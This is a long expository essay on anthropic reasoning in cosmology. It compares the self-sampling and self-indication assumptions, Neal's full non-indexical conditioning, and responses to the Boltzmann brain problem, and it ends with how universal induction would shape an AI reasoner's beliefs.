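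Hartle and Srednicki take the number of humans to be 6.57 billion. Suppose theory A predicts 10¹² Jovians, both theories predict the number of humans correctly, and each has a prior probability of 50%.

The self-sampling assumption (SSA), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated, is to reason as if you were a random sample from the observers in your reference class. Let the class be all intelligent beings in the solar system. Theory B gives the observation "I am human" a likelihood of 1. Theory A gives it

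6.57 × 10⁹ / (6.57 × 10⁹ + 10¹²) ≈ 0.0065.

The probability of theory A falls to 0.0065/(1 + 0.0065), or about 0.65%, so we would have nearly ruled out Jovians without observing Jupiter.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) increases a theory's weight, before other evidence, in proportion to the number of observers the theory contains. Theory A contains about 153 times as many observers as theory B, so SIA raises its odds to about 153 to 1. Observing that one is human then divides those odds by the same factor, which returns the probability of theory A to 50%.

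Hartle and Srednicki also get 50%, but without either assumption. Our data include the number of humans and nothing about the number of Jovians, so they add up the probabilities of every possible number of Jovians, J:

P(data|T) = Σ P(6.57 × 10⁹ humans and J Jovians | T).

The sum is the probability that the theory gives to the correct number of humans. This probability is the same for both theories, so the odds stay even.

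### The selection fallacy

Hartle and Srednicki argue that the factor of 0.0065 would be right if someone had drawn one intelligent being at random from the whole solar system and found a human. But no one made such a draw; beings on Earth noticed that they exist and called themselves humans, and any beings on Jupiter played no part in this. Hartle and Srednicki call it the selection fallacy to calculate as though a random process had picked us when there is no evidence of one. They also point out that their paper has two human authors. If noticing that one is human were an independent random draw, they would have to square the factor, which would cut the likelihood of theory A to about one in 23,000.

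They conclude that observers whose data differ from ours are irrelevant to testing a theory. Anyone who prefers theories that make us typical can give them higher priors, but should say so openly. Such preferences have a poor record. Christiaan Huygens argued in 1698 that because the Earth is a planet like the others, the others probably have inhabitants too. His reasoning favours the existence of inhabitants of Jupiter, but assuming that humans are typical intelligent beings counts against it.

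In a large universe, this rule can leave an observation almost useless for choosing between theories. Hartle and Srednicki illustrate this with a model universe that passes through many cycles, each either red or blue. Suppose there are 1,000 cycles, each with a 10% chance of containing observers. Every cycle is red under one theory, and only 100 are red under another. We see red. The probability that somebody sees red is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, where n is the number of red cycles. This is 0.99997 under the second theory and even closer to 1 under the first, so our observation barely distinguishes them. If we reason as typical observers, the same observation favours the all-red theory by 10 to 1.

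If observers are so rare that there is probably at most one in the history of the universe, counting only whether somebody sees red also gives 10 to 1. The two methods disagree only when a theory predicts many observers, as eternal inflation does. Hartle and Srednicki accept the consequence that our data cannot distinguish between theories that are certain to produce those data somewhere.

*Typicality Derived* (Page 2008) shows how strange it is to use only the fact that somebody made a given observation. Suppose that a billion identical observers, far apart, each toss 20 coins, and you get 20 tails. With fair coins the chance of that is less than one in a million, so you would suspect that the coins are biased. But the chance that at least one of the billion observers gets 20 tails with fair coins differs from 1 by less than 10⁻⁴¹⁴. If you can use only the fact that somebody got 20 tails,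 you have no reason to doubt the coins. Page quotes Bousso, Freivogel and Yang, who objected that this rule would "put an end to experimental science".

### Page's normalization principle

In his first reply, *Typicality Defended*, Page (2007) attributed the problem to probabilities that add up to more than 1. His normalization principle requires that the likelihoods a theory gives to all possible sets of data add up to 1.

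Suppose a theory guarantees one region where an observer sees data D1 and 999 regions where an observer sees D2. The probability that D1 exists somewhere is 1, and so is the probability that D2 does. Page calls these third-person probabilities, and they can add up to 2 because both D1 and D2 can exist. But each observer sees only one of the two, so the first-person probabilities have to sum to 1. If all 1,000 regions count equally, they are 0.001 for D1 and 0.999 for D2, so someone who sees D1 should give the theory a likelihood of 0.001.

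Page agrees that nobody selected us. He compares our situation with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every outcome of a measurement occurs on some branch and nothing selects one of them. Physicists who accept that interpretation still test theories by calculating as if a single outcome had been selected with a certain probability. Page jokingly calls this the "Copenhagen fallacy", after the interpretation in which a measurement does select an outcome. He thinks an observer in a large universe may likewise reason as if selected from its many observers. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because no accepted theory assigns a weight to each observer as quantum mechanics does to each branch.

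He also warns that Hartle and Srednicki's rule makes it too easy for a theory to succeed. The theory that everything possible exists is very simple and is certain to produce our data somewhere, so the rule would favor it over nearly every rival. The normalization principle instead requires the theory's probability to be spread over every possible observation, which leaves almost none for ours.

Page does not require that we be typical. A simple theory that makes us unusual can still have the highest posterior probability if its prior is high enough, just as most people reject solipsism even though it would make their own experiences more probable.

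However, the normalization principle does not by itself favour typicality, since probabilities of 0.5 for D1 and 0.5 for D2 also sum to 1. The figures of 0.001 and 0.999 come from giving every region equal weight, a disputed assumption that Page calls reasonable.

### Which observers to count

Garriga and Vilenkin defend equal weights by choosing the reference class carefully. Their ideal class contains all observers who have exactly the same information. Eternal inflation produces infinitely many of them, and none can tell which one she is. When they all carry out a measurement, the class splits according to the result, and the probability of each result is the fraction of the class that gets it. Defining that fraction still requires a measure. Their approach is a good answer to the complaint that observers with different data are irrelevant, since before the measurement their data were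 the same as ours.

Nobody can calculate anything for a class that narrow, so physicists use wider ones, such as the one used to calculate the cosmological constant. Members of a wide class may have relevant information that the calculation ignores. Until someone can do a finer calculation, Garriga and Vilenkin fall back on their betting policy, under which more members win than lose.

They illustrate this with a universe that has equal numbers of large civilizations, with 900 citizens each, and small ones, with 100 each. Nobody knows the size of their own civilization, but each civilization has one astronomer, who is about to make an observation that will reveal it.

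- Half of all astronomers live in large civilizations, so an astronomer should give "large" a probability of 50%.
- Of every 1,000 citizens, 900 live in large civilizations, so an ordinary citizen should give it 90%.

With ten civilizations of each size, if everyone bets on "large", 10 of the 20 astronomers win, and so do 9,000 of the 10,000 citizens. An astronomer who gives "large" a 50% chance should therefore advise the citizens to give it 90%. If she picks one citizen as a friend, the friend should return to 50%, because the chance of being picked is 1/900 in a large civilization and 1/100 in a small one, which cancels the citizen's 9 to 1 odds.

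The betting argument works here because both kinds of civilization exist. It is less convincing when the choice is between rival theories, only one of which can be true. Suppose every intelligent being in the solar system bets that its own kind is the majority. If theory A is true, this policy produces more winners than losers, as Garriga and Vilenkin say it will, but the winners are a trillion Jovians and the losers are all 6.57 billion humans.

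Garisto (2020), in *How to Select Observers*, argues that many disputes about observers come from confusing these two situations. Suppose a prison has a block of two cells and a block of six, all full, and you learn that you are in cell number 2. Each block has one such cell, so the chance that you are in the small block is 1/2. Now suppose you choose at random between an urn with two numbered balls and an urn with six, then draw number 2. The chance of drawing it was 1/2 from the small urn and 1/6 from the large one, so the probability that you chose the small urn is 3/4. In the prison, the larger block gets extra weight from SSA alone because more prisoners live there, but the larger urn gets no such weight. Garisto calls SIA a "kludge factor" because it adds the weight in both cases, and holds that it gives the wrong answer when theories are mutually exclusive.

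Garriga and Vilenkin do use SIA to answer the Jovian example. They imagine someone who knows only that he is an intelligent being in the solar system, gives theory A extra weight for that reason, and then looks out the window and sees Earth. As in the calculation above, the odds return to their original values. They describe SIA as "somewhat controversial" and adopt it only for the sake of argument.

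### The presumptuous philosopher

In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) describes the problems that arise with and without SIA. SSA alone leads to the Doomsday Argument. You are roughly the 60 billionth human. Your chance of having that place in the sequence is one in 200 billion if there will be 200 billion humans, and a thousand times smaller if there will be 200 trillion. SSA therefore multiplies the odds of early extinction by a thousand. Neal finds this absurd, mainly because the answer depends on whom one includes in the reference class. SIA cancels the effect by favouring the longer future by the same factor.

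But SIA leads to Bostrom's problem of the presumptuous philosopher. In it, two cosmological theories are equally plausible on ordinary evidence, but one predicts ten trillion intelligent species and the other predicts ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA concludes that the first is a trillion times more probable. Physicists then run an experiment that favours the second theory, with a one in a million chance of being wrong. The philosopher still favours the first theory, at odds of a million to one.

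Neal proposes dropping both assumptions. His rule, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), is to condition on everything you know, including the fact that someone with all your memories exists, but to leave out the fact that this person is you. The rule is called "non-indexical" because of this omission.

The probability you assign to a hypothesis can depend on how much of your evidence you condition on. Suppose you take part in an experiment with between 1 and 20 subjects, each number being equally likely. Each subject tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that some subject got this sequence, the probability that there are 20 subjects rises from 5% to 6.9%. But you also know that this subject has your hair colour, schooling and taste in food. The chance ε that any one subject matches all this is tiny, so the chance that at least one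 of n subjects does is very nearly nε. The probability of 20 subjects is then 20/210, or 9.5%. You would get the same answer by conditioning on the fact that you were recruited.

FNC gives 50% for the Jovians, because both theories contain the same number of humans and so the same chance that a human with your memories exists. It usually agrees with SSA and SIA combined, and Neal shows why the combination does not depend on the reference class. Suppose a theory has n observers in the class, and d of them have your data. SIA multiplies the theory's prior by n, and SSA gives your data a likelihood of d/n, so n cancels. The class only has to include everyone who could have had your data.

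Neal also tests rules by asking whether two people who share all their information would agree. Suppose there are 100 humans and either 10 or 100 Jovians, and as many humans as possible are paired one-to-one with Jovian friends. Under SSA, a human who has a friend and counts only humans will favour 100 Jovians by 10 to 1, because with 10 Jovians only 10 of the 100 humans would have friends. The Jovian friend, who counts only Jovians, expected to have a human friend in either case and so gains no evidence. They agree if both use SIA or FNC, or if both use SSA and count humans and Jovians together.

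FNC does not avoid the presumptuous philosopher problem. A theory with a trillion times as many species makes your exact memories a trillion times more likely to occur somewhere. Neal accepts this result when the theories disagree about how densely observers are spread through a universe of a given size, but he thinks no clear conclusion follows when they disagree about the universe's size. He is also cautious about universes so large that your memories probably occur more than once, such as those produced by eternal inflation. The probability that someone in such a universe has your memories approaches 1 under every theory, so FNC has the same problem as Hartle and Srednicki's rule.

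### Treating typicality as a hypothesis

In the later paper *Science in a Very Large Universe*, Srednicki and Hartle (2009) granted that the probability of our data existing somewhere cannot distinguish between theories of a very large universe. They added a "xerographic distribution", named after photocopying, which gives the probability that we are any particular one of the copies with our data. No theory of physics determines this distribution, so they proposed testing it jointly with the theory. Typicality is then one hypothesis among several about the distribution. They acknowledged that ordinary laboratory work assumes typicality, since an experimenter takes her run of results to be normal and not one of the rare misleading runs.

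*Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (Azhar 2015) applies this method to the model with red and blue cycles. For any fixed theory, assuming that we are typical of the observers who see red gives our data the highest likelihood. This need not be true when the theory varies too. Suppose there are three cycles, each with a probability p of containing observers.

| Theory | We are typical of | Likelihood of seeing red | If p = 0.5 | If p = 0.8 |
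|---|---|---|---|---|
| One red cycle | observers who see red | p | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Only the first two red | all observers in those two cycles | p(2 − p) | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Two red cycles | all observers | ⅔p(p² − 3p + 3) | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The combination in the second row always beats the one in the first, but the one in the third row does so only when p is below about 0.63. Azhar concludes that we should look for the best combination of theory and assumption, and infer from it how typical we are.

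The result is correct, but it weakens the principle of mediocrity less than it seems to. The theory in the second row would have the same likelihood, p(2 − p), if we assumed that we are typical of everyone who sees red, so its advantage comes entirely from having more red cycles. Defining the reference class as people who see red also includes the observation in the definition, whereas Garriga and Vilenkin leave a measured value out of the definition when they want to explain it.

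Azhar's other argument suggests that data may not settle the matter. In *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016), he uses simplified models of dark matter to show that assumptions about typicality change how many kinds of dark matter particle a theory predicts. Different combinations of theory and assumption can also predict the same number, so measuring that number would not tell us which combination is right.

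### Full indexical conditioning

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, include the fact that Neal leaves out. Their likelihood is the probability that someone with your exact memories exists, multiplied by the probability that a random draw from the reference class would then pick that person. The first factor is the FNC likelihood, and the second resembles SSA.

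The second factor removes the presumptuous philosopher's trillion-to-one odds, because a theory with more observers gives your memories more chances to occur but gives each observer a smaller chance of being drawn. But for the Jovians, it brings back the 0.65%. Brewer and colleagues accept conclusions of this kind. They imagine a woman who has spent her life in a jail cell and knows only that she was born in Wales. If she starts with a 50% probability that Wales has more people than the United States, she should raise it to 75%. She would be wrong, but any statistical method misleads the few people who get unusual data.

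They also answer the charge of a selection fallacy. In the Monty Hall problem, a prize lies behind one of three doors, and we can give each door a probability of one third without believing that anyone chose the prize's door at random. In their view, a random draw is likewise only a way of describing equal probabilities.

Their boldest claim is that the reference class makes no difference to the conclusions as long as it is large enough for the question. They argue that it seems to matter only when one writes the unknowns as population sizes instead of proportions, though they leave a formal theory for later work. The Jovian example casts doubt on this claim. If the class also includes 10¹⁵ insects that exist under both theories, the chance of drawing any particular human is only 0.1% lower under theory A than under theory B, and the probability of Jovians rises from 0.65% to just under 50%.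 Using proportions does not help, because each theory fixes the population sizes and therefore the proportions.

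## How to judge a theory full of Boltzmann brains, and which rule an AI should use

The usual argument against a theory full of Boltzmann brains is that if it were true, we would almost certainly be Boltzmann brains, and we are not, so it is false. With SSA, we can express this argument in terms of likelihoods. Carroll compares two imaginary universes, one short-lived and one long-lived. Nearly all observers in the short-lived universe are ordinary, but only about one in e^(10¹²²) is ordinary in the long-lived one. Being ordinary would therefore be overwhelming evidence against the long-lived universe. Carroll also wants to reject such theories, but he thinks this argument fails because we have no evidence that we are ordinary.

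### What a fluctuation can look like

We can't rule out being chance fluctuations just because we seem to have arms and legs, since fluctuations also produce whole people, and people sitting in offices. Such people are much rarer than bare brains, but in the long-lived universe they still vastly outnumber ordinary people in offices. Pointing a telescope at the microwave background, which looks like a relic of the Big Bang, doesn't rule it out either, because the radiation that enters the telescope comes from just outside it and could also have formed by chance.

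Feynman's test was to look again, because order that arose by chance should not last. If we look a second later and the microwave background is still there, our evidence is now a memory of having looked twice. But most observers with that memory in the long-lived universe fluctuated into existence with it. The same objection applies to every further check.

SIA blocks the simple argument even for someone who somehow knew he was ordinary. As with the Jovians, combining SIA with SSA cancels the total number of observers. That leaves only the number of ordinary observers, which is the same in both universes, so the odds don't change.

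FNC does not solve the problem either. In Carroll's version, you consider only observers with exactly your data and give each an equal chance of being you. This excludes bare brains in empty space, just as it excludes Jovians. But fluctuated observers with exactly your data far outnumber the ordinary ones, so you should still conclude that you are a fluctuation. Neal's original rule gives a worse result. The chance that someone with your memories exists is close to 1 in the long-lived universe and tiny in the short-lived one, so the rule favours the universe full of brains.

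One could stipulate that we are among the ordinary observers, using Srednicki and Hartle's xerographic distribution. Carroll thinks this is cheating, because it sorts observers by a fact that none of them can check.

### Cognitive instability

Carroll's own objection to these theories is that they undermine the reasoning that leads to them:

1. Our observations and calculations lead us to a theory of physics.
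2. The theory predicts that nearly all observers with our exact data are fluctuations.
3. We are therefore probably fluctuations.
4. A fluctuation's memories have no connection with the past. Nobody carried out the experiments it remembers, and its knowledge of physics got into its head by chance.
5. We therefore have no reason to trust the observations and calculations in step 1.

The philosopher David Albert had already called similar situations in statistical mechanics "cognitively unstable". The theory is consistent and could be true, but if it is, nobody who believes it has a good reason to. Ordinary observers avoid the problem because their universe began in a highly ordered state, which makes records and memories reliable.

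No observation could make it less likely that we are Boltzmann brains, since the record of that observation might be a fluctuation too. Carroll therefore proposes giving theories full of Boltzmann brains a prior of zero, or very close to it, "if only on pragmatic grounds".

He says explicitly that this is not evidence against them. If you learn that your only witness is a liar, you should return to what you believed before the testimony, not conclude that the opposite is true. Similarly, steps 1 to 5 are a good reason not to believe a theory full of Boltzmann brains, but they do not show that the universe lacks them. Carroll needs that stronger conclusion because he wants cosmologists to change or abandon any model that has the problem.

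There is a decent practical argument for assuming that our memories are reliable. If they are not, no method of reasoning will help us, so we lose nothing by the assumption. But this supports only the assumption that we are ordinary observers, which is compatible with any number of Boltzmann brains forming in the distant future. Carroll considers this option and rejects it, repeating his objection that it relies on a fact about ourselves we cannot check. He adds that there is no sharp line between observers fooled by chance and people who are merely mistaken. Both points are fair, but a near-zero prior for the whole theory is no better supported by evidence than a near-zero prior for being a Boltzmann brain, and it commits us to much more about the universe.

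Cosmologists still use cognitive stability as a test. *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality* (Shimon 2025) compares two descriptions of our universe. In the usual one, space expands and particles have constant masses. In the other, space is static and the masses grow. Shimon finds that Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers in the first description but not in the second, because heavier brains are exponentially harder to make. Shimon prefers the second because it is cognitively stable, but also holds that no observation can distinguish the two. Two descriptions of the same universe should agree on how many brains form in it, so at least one of the counts is probably wrong, and cognitive instability doesn't help us find out which.

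### Page's reply

Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees that these theories are cognitively unstable but thinks Bayes's theorem is enough to reject them. Fluctuations can produce any experience, and most possible experiences are disordered. A theory full of Boltzmann brains therefore spreads its probability over a huge number of these, leaving little for an orderly experience like ours.

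To make this precise, Page supposes that there are N_O possible ordered observations and N_D disordered ones. In the theory without brains, ordinary observers make each ordered observation equally often, so the one we actually make has a likelihood of 1/N_O. In the theory with brains, ordinary observers make each ordered observation n times, and brains make every observation, ordered or not, p times. The likelihood of ours is then

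(n + p) / [(n + p)N_O + pN_D].

Write d for the number of possible disordered observations per ordered one, and b for the number of observations by Boltzmann brains per observation by an ordinary observer. Dividing the first likelihood by the second gives

(1 + d)(1 + b) / (1 + b + d).

Page does not put numbers into the formula. If d is 10⁶ and b is 10⁹, for example, the theory without brains gains a factor of about 999,000. The theory with brains may deserve a higher prior if it is simpler, but it would have to start out about a million times more probable for the two to end up equally probable.

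The gain cannot exceed 1 + d, however many brains there are, so the e^(10¹²²) of the simple argument shrinks to the number of disordered experiences per ordered one. Page thinks this number is very large, which is plausible, but does not estimate it.

It also matters whether disordered experiences are counted. If the reference class contains only observers whose thoughts are coherent enough to test a theory, d is zero and the formula gives exactly 1, so the theory without Boltzmann brains gains nothing. The whole result therefore depends on the choice of reference class, which is an old difficulty.

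Page's reply also relies on his normalization principle. Under Hartle and Srednicki's original rule, the odds would not change, because ordinary observers are certain to make our observation in both theories. Barnes (2017), in *Testing the Multiverse*, agrees with Page here: "Every observer counts, not just those who observe exactly what we observe."

Barnes separates the question of how brains affect a theory's likelihood from the "Boltzmann Me" problem, the worry that I am a fluctuation myself. Page's calculation answers only the first question. With the numbers above, p is about 1,000 times n, so if the theory with brains is true, 99.9% of those who make our observation are brains. Page avoids the worry because his calculation makes that theory improbable. Someone who also accepts SIA cannot avoid it this way, because SIA multiplies the prior of the theory with brains by about a billion.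 That more than cancels Page's factor, and the theory with brains ends up favored by about 1,000 to 1.

### Is counting the right way to get a probability?

Step 3 of Carroll's argument infers a probability from a number of observers. Jones and Müller (2026), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, point out that the simple argument relies on the same inference. Suppose that M of the N observers with your data are Boltzmann brains. Both arguments assume that you should assign a probability of about M/N to soon seeing the microwave background give way to thermal noise.

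Physics can supply M and N, but no law of physics turns them into a probability for what you will see next. That takes a further rule, such as the philosopher Adam Elga's principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to each of your possible locations. Elga defended it with a thought experiment about two copies of one person whose futures are much alike. Jones and Müller doubt that it extends to enormous numbers of copies with completely different futures. It cannot work for infinitely many copies, because no uniform distribution exists over them.

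They are right that rejecting a cosmology because of its Boltzmann brains requires a premise from outside physics. But the premise is hard to give up entirely because, as Srednicki and Hartle acknowledged, ordinary laboratory work relies on something very similar.

Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst raised a different objection in 2025. As *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) describes it, we cannot start from the laws of physics and conclude that we are Boltzmann brains, because a Boltzmann brain could not have learned those laws scientifically. This is close to Carroll's step 5, but it leads to a different remedy. Wolpert and his co-authors would take as given some coarse information about the universe at the Big Bang and at present, and remain as uncertain as possible about the rest of its history. Ebtekar and colleagues reply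 that nobody directly observes the universe at either moment. The reply is strongest for the Big Bang, because we know about it only through present records, and the reliability of those records is in question.

### Universal induction

Ebtekar and colleagues focus mainly on machine learning, particularly on why a system trained on some data does well on new data. They illustrate the difficulty with an unknown function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. Suppose you learn that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and you want to predict where it sends 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer. If you start by treating every function as equally probable, the three observations don't help you make that prediction.

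Such results, called No Free Lunch theorems, show that a learner needs some bias before it sees any data. It cannot get its first bias from experience, because learning which biases work also requires a bias.

In an appendix, Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the Boltzmann brain problem is another case of this, and that it arises even if the universe contains no brains at all. Nearly all possible states of the universe are disordered, so someone who treats them all as equally probable should expect chaos, regardless of their memories. Knowing the laws of physics does not help, because a belief that starts at maximum entropy stays there. Being able to rewrite the laws would not help either, as long as entropy still could not fall. To record a measurement, a memory must begin in a known state, such as all zeros. Clearing it means moving entropy somewhere that has room for it, and a universe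 at maximum entropy has no such place.

They then allow the reasoner one gigabyte of memory whose contents it knows. It can now make some measurements, but the entropy it assigns to the universe is never more than one gigabyte below the maximum. In physical units this is less than 10⁻¹³ joules per kelvin, far too little to support a belief in stars or planets.

Their remedy is a bias towards short programs, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Imagine a universal computer, one that can run any program, and choose its program by tossing a coin for each bit. Let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with the string x. A program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L), so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. After seeing x, the reasoner gives the continuation y a probability proportional to

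M(xy) / M(x).

The method gives most of the probability to continuations that a short program would print after x. In the example above, "return the input" is a very short program, so the method favours 0 as the answer.

Ebtekar and colleagues credit the application to Boltzmann brains to work published by Marcus Hutter, one of the three authors, in 2010 and by Markus Müller from 2020. A future in which life on Earth goes on as usual continues the patterns in your memory, while a sudden burst of thermal noise does not. The method therefore predicts that ordinary life will continue, even if you know the universe is full of Boltzmann brains.

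A rough calculation shows why the number of Boltzmann brains has little effect on their total weight. To predict what one observer will see, a program must include the laws of the universe and directions for locating that observer. Locating one particular brain among N takes about log₂N bits, which divides its weight by N. The weights of all N brains therefore add up to about the same total whatever N is, and only a minute share of that total belongs to brains whose data match yours. Ordinary observers live soon after the Big Bang, so the directions for locating one of them are much shorter.

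### Objections to putting induction before counting

Müller defends this position against the philosopher Kelvin McQueen in *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), a paper they wrote together as opponents. McQueen thinks a physical world exists independently of observers, and Müller disagrees. In Müller's view, which he calls algorithmic idealism, a person at any moment is only a pattern of information, and the physical world is a regularity in how such patterns follow one another. On this view, there is no fact about whether you are the ordinary observer or one of the brains, just as there is no fact about whether the number five is the fingers of your left hand or your right. You can only ask what you will experience next, and you can use universal induction to predict that. Müller concludes that cosmologists cannot reject a model for having too many Boltzmann brains.

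McQueen asks what these probabilities are probabilities of. If a self moves from one pattern to the next, we can count selves after all, and some patterns might have nobody in them. A friend could pass into a Boltzmann brain's experience while you went on talking to the body left behind. If a self is only a bundle of connected patterns, it is unclear what connects the patterns without a physical world. Müller answers that physicists use quantum mechanics successfully without agreeing on what its probabilities mean. That is true, but anyone can repeat a quantum experiment and check the statistics, whereas Müller's predictions about duplicated observers are private to the person who makes them. Müller accepts that this point needs more work.

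McQueen also objects that a Boltzmann brain's pattern might contain traces of the chaos around it, in which case universal induction would predict the brain's disintegration. The objection parallels Müller's example of an insect crawling towards the edge of a table, whose nervous system may carry information about the edge that makes a fall predictable even if the insect is unaware of it. Müller replies that in nearly all fluctuations the brain and its surroundings are almost uncorrelated, so the brain contains no such traces. Both agree that the theory still has to explain how people should reason when they are aware of only part of their own state.

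If McQueen is right that there is a physical world, and that world is full of Boltzmann brains, then nearly everyone who has your data and expects life to go on as usual will be wrong. Under Garriga and Vilenkin's policy of betting so that most people in your position win, you should therefore expect to disintegrate. Müller avoids this problem because he denies that you are any particular one of these observers.

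Ebtekar and colleagues offer a different defence, a theorem about prediction. It shows that another method can beat universal induction on a stream of data only by as much as its code already contains information about that data, plus a fixed constant. This guarantee is strong, but it compares methods by their performance on a single stream, not by how many copies of an observer would do well by following them.

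Critics also point out that no computer can carry out the method exactly, and that what counts as a short program depends on the programming language. A suitable choice of language can make the method favour any chosen sequences up to a given length. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by measuring length relative to everything the reasoner already has access to, including its software and stored data. This seems reasonable for a program with an internet connection, but it is less convincing against Boltzmann brains, because the argument about them puts all stored information in doubt.

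### What a machine would believe

Carroll and Page wrote about how scientists should judge cosmological theories. Ebtekar and colleagues provide the link to AI. They suggest that general-purpose systems can aim to approximate universal induction and that the leading ones may already do so roughly. They cite work by Jordi Grau-Moya and others, who trained a neural network on the output of random programs and got it to approximate Solomonoff's method on new sequences. They also cite a proof that wide networks with random weights are disproportionately likely to compute functions that much narrower networks could compute. A narrow network is not quite a short program, and Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the bias extends to short programs in general. None of this evidence concerns what an AI model concludes about Boltzmann brains.

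We can still work out what each rule implies for a machine that follows it. The table uses the illustrative numbers from Page's formula and gives the two theories equal priors, except in the row for Carroll's proposal.

| Rule | Verdict on the two theories | What the machine believes about itself if it accepts the theory with brains |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, counting all experiences | About a million to 1 against brains | 99.9% likely to be a brain |
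| SSA, counting only coherent observers | Even odds | 99.9% likely to be a brain |
| SSA and SIA together | About 1,000 to 1 for brains | 99.9% likely to be a brain |
| FNC, if its exact memories are rare under both theories | About 1,000 to 1 for brains | No answer without a further rule |
| FNC, if they are certain to occur under both | Even odds | No answer without a further rule |
| Carroll's near-zero prior | Almost certainly no brains | The question hardly arises |
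| Universal induction | Depends on simplicity and fit, not on the number of brains | Expects ordinary experience to continue |

With SIA, the odds in favour of a theory grow with the number of Boltzmann brains it predicts, so a theory with enough of them would be favoured despite any fixed amount of astronomical evidence against it. With SSA, the result depends on which experiences the designer tells the AI to count.

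Ebtekar and colleagues recommend universal induction because a machine that treated every state of the universe as equally probable could learn nothing useful. Their rule would also let the machine accept a cosmology full of Boltzmann brains if that theory were simple and fitted the data. Carroll, by contrast, thinks physicists should reject such a theory before looking at any data.
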